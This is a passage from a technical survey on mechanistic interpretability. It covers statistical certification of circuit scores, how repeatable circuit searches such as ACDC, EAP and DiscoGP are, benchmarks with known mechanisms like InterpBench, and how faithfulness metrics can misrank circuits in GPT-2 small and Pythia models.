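The simplest repair replaces $\delta$ with a smaller allowance at each step,

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

These allowances add up to $\delta$ over all possible looks. After 2,000 prompts at $\delta = 0.05$, the margin grows from 0.030 to 0.070.

A second method gives much narrower margins when the scores vary little. For every candidate average $m$, the software starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the true average is different:

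$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(y_t - m)\big)$$

Here $y_t$ is the score on prompt $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is a stake that depends only on earlier scores. If $m$ is the true average, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the software rules out any $m$ whose capital reaches 20. If every score is 0.97 and the stake is always 0.5, the capital against $m = 0.5$ grows by a factor of 1.235 per prompt and passes 20 after 15 prompts.

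Asiaee tested both methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, measuring how much of the clean logit difference returned after patching a circuit into a corrupted run. For a 13-head circuit, the betting method needed 102 prompt pairs to establish an average recovery of at least 90%, and the simpler method needed 1,875. For a circuit of only three name mover heads, the betting method needed 110 pairs.

Both methods can cover a sweep of $K$ heads if each head gets an error allowance of $\delta/K$, which is the Bonferroni correction. For 1,024 heads and 2,000 prompts, this widens the simpler margin only from 0.070 to 0.081, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of heads. With random controls, the correction multiplies the number of draws by the number of heads.

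The guarantee applies to the score as defined, and Asiaee's recovery score can favour useless heads because the software clips it, raising negative values to 0 and lowering values above 1 to 1. Suppose patching a head moves the logit difference halfway towards the clean value on half of the prompts and equally far in the wrong direction on the rest. The head's average recovery is 0, but its average after clipping is 0.25. With enough prompts, the method would correctly certify a score above 0.2 for this head, even though it has no average effect. Scoring random heads the same way would show how much of the 0.25 comes from clipping.

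## Whether searches repeat and recover known mechanisms

A circuit that passes the tests in the previous section does better than most random circuits of its size. But a second run of the same search may return a different circuit, and either circuit may differ from the mechanism the model uses for the task. Researchers therefore repeat searches to check whether they return the same circuit, and run them on models whose mechanism is already known to check whether they recover it.

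### Measuring the overlap between two circuits

The usual measure is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union. It divides the number of parts that two circuits share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports two circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. They share 96, so the union has $1{,}158 + 1{,}289 - 96 = 2{,}351$ connections and the Jaccard index is $96/2{,}351$, or 4.1%.

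The index is low even for lists that overlap substantially. Two lists of 20 heads with 10 in common score only 10/30, or 33%. The index also needs a baseline, because two random sets of $a$ and $b$ connections out of $n$ share $ab/n$ on average. With GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, random circuits of these sizes would share about 46, for an index of 1.9%. The 4.1% score is about twice that, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. The number shared by chance has a standard deviation under 7, so 96 shared connections is well above what chance would produce.

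### Repeating a search

ACDC's result can depend on the order in which it visits the heads. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their numbering is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues shuffled the order of the heads within each layer and changed nothing else, including the threshold.

| Value put in place of a cut connection | Average size | In every run | In at least one run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
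| Its value on a corrupted prompt | 353 | 174 | 608 | 29% |
| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |

The ratio is stricter than a Jaccard index between two circuits, because adding runs can lower it but never raise it. If each run independently included a useful connection 90% of the time, only 12% of useful connections would appear in all 20 runs. The share of an average circuit that survived every reordering may be more informative. It was about half (174 connections) in the first row, but only about a seventh with zeros.

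Edge attribution patching (EAP) has no search order or random step, but it still returned different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the IOI prompts. The circuits overlapped less when they kept more connections. Chen and colleagues treat the names as irrelevant to the task, but some of the variation could reflect real differences in how the model processes them, since Kramár and colleagues found components that mattered for only one name.

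A third kind of search starts from random values and learns which connections to keep by gradient descent. DiscoGP, the version Chen and colleagues used most, found IOI circuits that overlapped by 18.5% when run from two random seeds. On eight other tasks, the overlap was between 19.7% and 26.4%. The 4.1% pair came from a modified search that penalised connections already in an earlier circuit. That pair shows that very different circuits exist, but 18.5% is a better guide to how similar the circuits from an ordinary repeat would be.

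For a sweep over heads, overlap between components matters more than overlap between connections. The two circuits with a 4.1% overlap in connections had a 64.2% overlap in components. But each circuit used around 70% of all components, so choosing components at random would have given an overlap of about 54%.

### Different circuits can carry out one mechanism

Two circuits with low overlap can still work the same way. In induction, for example, an induction head reads a record that a previous-token head has written. Suppose a model has three previous-token heads that write the same record and two induction heads that can each read any of them. One run might keep the connection from the first previous-token head to the first induction head, while another keeps the connection from the second previous-token head to the second induction head. These circuits carry out the same two steps, but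 their Jaccard index is 0 because they share no heads or connections.

Makou and colleagues tested for this on a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then other tokens, then A B C, and has to predict D. They drew the tokens from four bands, grouped by how common they were in the training data, and added a control that mixed the bands. The copying rule is the same in every band. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

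| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer to other bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

To measure transfer, they took the connections that appeared in only one condition's circuits and added them to the connections common to all five. The last column gives the average accuracy gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on the condition where ACDC found the added connections. If rare words had their own mechanism, the connections specific to rare words should have helped much less on the other conditions.

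In Pythia-1.4B, a circuit extracted for rare words and one extracted for common words share only about a third of their connections. Two runs on words from the same frequency band differ almost as much, so the small overlap alone doesn't show that the model handles rare and common words differently. Circuits from separate runs also worked about equally well on each other's data, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. In the four larger models, the connections present in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of what was missing from the core common to all five.

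The same procedure did find a difference where one existed. In the small transformers that Makou and colleagues trained on two rules, circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated runs on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

Some of their other evidence is weaker. They swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped-in stream at least 94% of the time. They did this at the layer where it worked best, usually near the end, where the stream may hold little besides the answer. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached that answer. Circuits also did slightly better on their own band, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, and this advantage was statistically significant in every model. It disappeared when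 they replaced cut connections with zeros, but zeros left the three largest models near chance, where an advantage would be hard to see.

The copying circuits therefore seem likely to share one mechanism, at least at the level of connections between components. It is less clear whether the model contains several complete routes or one route with many interchangeable connections. Makou and colleagues say that only targeted ablation of several circuits would provide evidence specifically for several complete routes.

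### How real the alternative circuits are

Chen and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that several distinct mechanisms for one task are active at the same time when the model runs normally. Their test is demanding in one respect, because a circuit has to do the task with every other connection set to zero. They call such circuits "sheaves". But a circuit passes if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, even if all its other predictions differ from the model's.

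If the two IOI circuits were separate mechanisms, deleting the first should leave the second working. When Chen and colleagues deleted the first circuit, accuracy fell from 100% to 46.2%, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. Perhaps both circuits depend on the 96 shared connections, or perhaps the rest of the model interferes once the first circuit is deleted. Neither explanation fits well with two independent mechanisms.

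Chen and colleagues' smallest circuit has three connections and reaches 86.7% accuracy. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the score of any name they attend to. With no input to its queries and keys, the head should spread its attention evenly over the sentence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. Chen and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but if it is right, the circuit uses a shortcut that has little to do with how the full model usually finds the name.

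Removing all three connections from the IOI circuits already found lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing. A new search with the three connections banned found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the usual mixture of sentences, but it succeeded on sentences with a single word order. Each word order is an easier task on its own. If every sentence is ordered like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right name always comes first, so a circuit could copy the first name without detecting that "John" is repeated. Success on the separate word orders therefore doesn't show that the mixed task has a replacement mechanism.

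The training target also matters. With Edge Pruning, another search based on gradient descent, the lowest overlap between IOI circuits was 6.4% when the target was only to choose the right name and 34.0% when it was to match the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary. Chen and colleagues think the second target creates an appearance of stability. Alternatively, a stricter target may rule out more of the wrong circuits.

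Their theorem on non-uniqueness supports this reading. The proof treats each connection as adding a fixed amount to the outputs, then compares the number of possible circuits with the number of outputs that one could tell apart. With $E$ connections, circuits of size $s$, and $D$ output scores that can each take $k$ distinguishable values, two circuits must give nearly the same outputs if

$$\binom{E}{s} > k^{D}$$

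GPT-2 small has about $10^{1937}$ possible circuits of 1,000 connections. Scoring two names on 100 prompts gives 200 scores. If each score can take 100 values, there are only $10^{400}$ possible outputs, so many circuits must give identical scores. Scoring all 50,257 tokens on the same prompts gives about 5 million scores. Even if each score can take only two values, the possible outputs far outnumber the circuits, so the argument no longer applies. The counting also shows only that two circuits agree with each other. Their agreement with the full model is an assumption of the proof.

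In very small networks, researchers can check every candidate explanation rather than search for one. Méloux and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) with networks trained on Boolean functions. Makou and colleagues report that the study found many circuits that made no errors, several valid interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size. This suggests that better searches alone won't produce a unique answer, because too many explanations meet the usual criteria.

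### Treating a circuit as an estimate

A second 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues treats circuit discovery as statistical estimation, much as the salmon paper treats explanations in general. According to Makou and colleagues' summary of the results, gradient-based attribution scores varied greatly between inputs, and the circuits also depended on the search settings.

Pomerants and colleagues kept only consistently selected heads for this reason. They also compared circuits by function. Their circuit for approximate repeats in protein sequences worked at least as well on exact repeats as the circuits found for exact repeats, but those circuits did not fully recover performance on approximate repeats. A Jaccard index is symmetric, so it could not have shown this difference.

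In a head sweep, the variation between samples of prompts is cheap to measure. If the sweep saves one score per head for every prompt, the researcher can resample the prompts and rank the heads again without running the model:

```python
# scores: [prompt, 144], one saved score per prompt and head
picks = torch.zeros(scores.shape[1])
for _ in range(1000):
    rows = torch.randint(len(scores), (len(scores),))
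    top = scores[rows].mean(0).abs().topk(20).indices
    picks[top] += 1
frequency = picks / 1000
```

A head that makes the top 20 in 990 of 1,000 resamples is secure there, while one that makes it in 550 could easily drop out with new prompts. Resampling tests only the choice of prompts from one collection. A change of template or corruption needs a new sweep, and ACDC needs a full rerun every time. Rerunning can also improve the result. Accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points when Makou and colleagues kept only the connections that most of their runs had selected.

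### Models whose mechanism is known

A search could return the same wrong circuit every time. To test for this, researchers need a model whose mechanism they know without having searched for it.

Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) compiles a program into transformer weights. A step that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head, and a step that transforms the value at one position becomes part of an MLP, so the programmer knows what each component does. InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) is a collection of small transformers, each trained so that its internals follow a specified circuit. Its developers call these models semi-synthetic because people choose the mechanism and training sets the weights.

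With a known circuit $G$, one can score a search's result $C$ by precision, the share of reported parts that are right, and recall, the share of right parts that the search reported:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|C \cap G|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|C \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Suppose the known circuit has 10 connections and a search returns 12, of which 8 are right. Precision is 8/12 (67%), recall is 8/10 (80%), and the Jaccard index is 8/14 (57%). False positives lower precision, and missed connections lower recall. A method that ranks connections gives different precision and recall values at every cut-off, which is why benchmarks often report AUROC instead.

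Even in a built model, it can be unclear what belongs in $G$. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an InterpBench task whose listed mechanism is a graph that translates into 30 connections. But the benchmark runs that mechanism by keeping whole components, which can send their outputs anywhere. To reproduce its behaviour exactly, Geng and colleagues had to include all 587 outgoing connections of those components. A search that returned exactly the 30 listed connections would have a recall of 100% if $G$ contains only those 30, but 5% if it contains all 587. Scoring heads and MLPs instead of connections avoids this problem, but it can't detect wrong connections between the right components.

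### When the worse circuit has the higher faithfulness

Most models have no known mechanism, so researchers judge circuits by faithfulness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that faithfulness changes with the kind of ablation, including what researchers put in place of the excluded parts.

The faithfulness formula in the attribution section shows how this can happen. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3. If activations outside the circuit are replaced with those from a counterfactual prompt, the circuit scores 2.7 and the empty circuit −3, so faithfulness is $5.7/6 = 0.95$. If they are replaced with zeros, the same circuit scores 0.6 and the empty circuit 0, so faithfulness is $0.6/3 = 0.2$.

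Later work has found that the result also depends on whether a test keeps whole components or only particular connections. When Makou and colleagues kept only the connections common to all conditions, accuracy in Pythia-1.4B was 85 percentage points lower than when they kept every outgoing connection of the same components. Tests of a list of heads usually keep every outgoing connection, which is more lenient, because the list doesn't specify connections.

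Geng and colleagues asked whether faithfulness at least ranks circuits correctly. They used ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks with published circuits. For each task they ran four searches with 30 seeds each, using 100 prompts per seed, and trimmed every result to the size of the reference circuit. The fourth search, edge subnetwork probing, uses optimisation to learn which connections to keep. The searches produced 1,680 circuits, some of them duplicates.

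They then measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 validation prompts, as the negative KL divergence from the full model's predictions. To measure behaviour, they used a separate 100 prompts, replaced the activations of everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, and counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For the task of comparing years, they counted valid answers instead. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with worse behaviour has the higher faithfulness. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs. Its columns differ in the tasks and in what replaced the excluded connections during the faithfulness test.

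| Search | Published, other prompts | Published, means | Published, zeros | InterpBench, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 7.2 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 2.5 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 8.4 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 | 16.2 |

Choosing the more faithful of two circuits would therefore have picked the worse one in 13 to 24% of pairs on the published tasks, even under the most favourable replacement. Many of these mistakes were small. In the first column, the worse circuit was worse by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, or one or two prompts out of 100, so the order of some pairs would probably reverse on a new set of prompts. The columns for means and zeros also partly compare two kinds of ablation, because Geng and colleagues always measured behaviour with activations from other prompts.

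Some failures are too large to attribute to chance. In a separate experiment without any search, Geng and colleagues made new circuits by replacing parts of the reference circuit with other parts. On the task of comparing years, faithfulness with zeros misranked 53.4% of pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected from random guessing, and the circuit it ranked higher was worse by 25.5 points on average.

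They attribute the problem to the altered inputs that a circuit receives when everything around it changes. To test this, they restored some of the excluded activations to their normal values in 100 misranked pairs. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, both on the prompts used to choose what to restore and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and restored activations can supply information that the circuit doesn't compute. It would help to know how often the same procedure can turn a correct ranking into a wrong one.

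#### What the reference circuits are

Geng and colleagues call the four published tasks the Human suite because earlier researchers worked out the reference circuits by analysing a trained model. The tasks are IOI, comparing years, completing Python documentation and predicting acronyms. The reference circuits could be wrong. The Python documentation circuit matches its model's answers on only 34% of held-out prompts, and three of the four searches did better on average. In the tests described earlier, Shi and colleagues had already found unnecessary connections in the circuits for IOI and comparing years.

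"Better" and "worse" in this study refer to behaviour, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match a model's answers without being its mechanism. On all ten of their InterpBench tasks, for example, EAP-IG's circuits matched the model's answers at least as often, on average, as the known mechanism did. Yet each task had 25 to 30 different EAP-IG circuits of the same size, so at most one per task could have been exactly the known mechanism. Their IOI prompts also all used the same word order, with the right name first, so a circuit that always chose the first name would have scored well.

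### From small built models to large trained ones

Precision and recall are available only for built models, but results on them may be weak evidence about trained models. In the table above, EAP-IG has the lowest misranking rate on InterpBench and the highest on the published tasks, while edge subnetwork probing shows the reverse. Part of this reversal comes from ties, which don't count as misranked. Nearly all the EAP-IG circuits on InterpBench matched the model perfectly, so there was often no worse circuit to choose.

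Similarly, in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, exact edge patching was among the best methods for IOI in GPT-2 small, but it was worse than random scores at finding the known circuit in the model they built. So failure on a built model is a reason to suspect a method, but it doesn't prove that the method will fail elsewhere.

Redundancy is one likely reason for such differences. The designer of a built model usually specifies one route to the answer, while a trained model may have backup heads and several heads that do the same job. Success on a built model therefore doesn't show how a search chooses between interchangeable parts, the choice that makes ACDC's results vary. The small transformers that Makou and colleagues trained on two rules are an intermediate case. Their mechanisms came from training, but one rule relied on attention heads and the other on MLPs, a much larger difference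 than most researchers hope to detect. Of ten such models, seven learned both rules and six passed the ablation check.

Larger models may also make searches less repeatable. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, the overlap between runs on the same band fell from 0.795 in the smallest model to 0.385 in the largest. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the smallest model's circuits contained about 31% of its connections and the largest model's about 3%. Random circuits of those sizes would have overlaps of about 0.18 and 0.01, so the largest model's circuits still overlapped far more than random ones would.

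None of these repeatability experiments used a large model by current standards. Chen and colleagues used GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and Makou and colleagues used models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues used GPT-2 small for three of their four published tasks and a four-layer model without MLPs for the fourth. A researcher who searches a model with 70 billion parameters can get direct evidence of how repeatable the result is only by repeating the search on that model.
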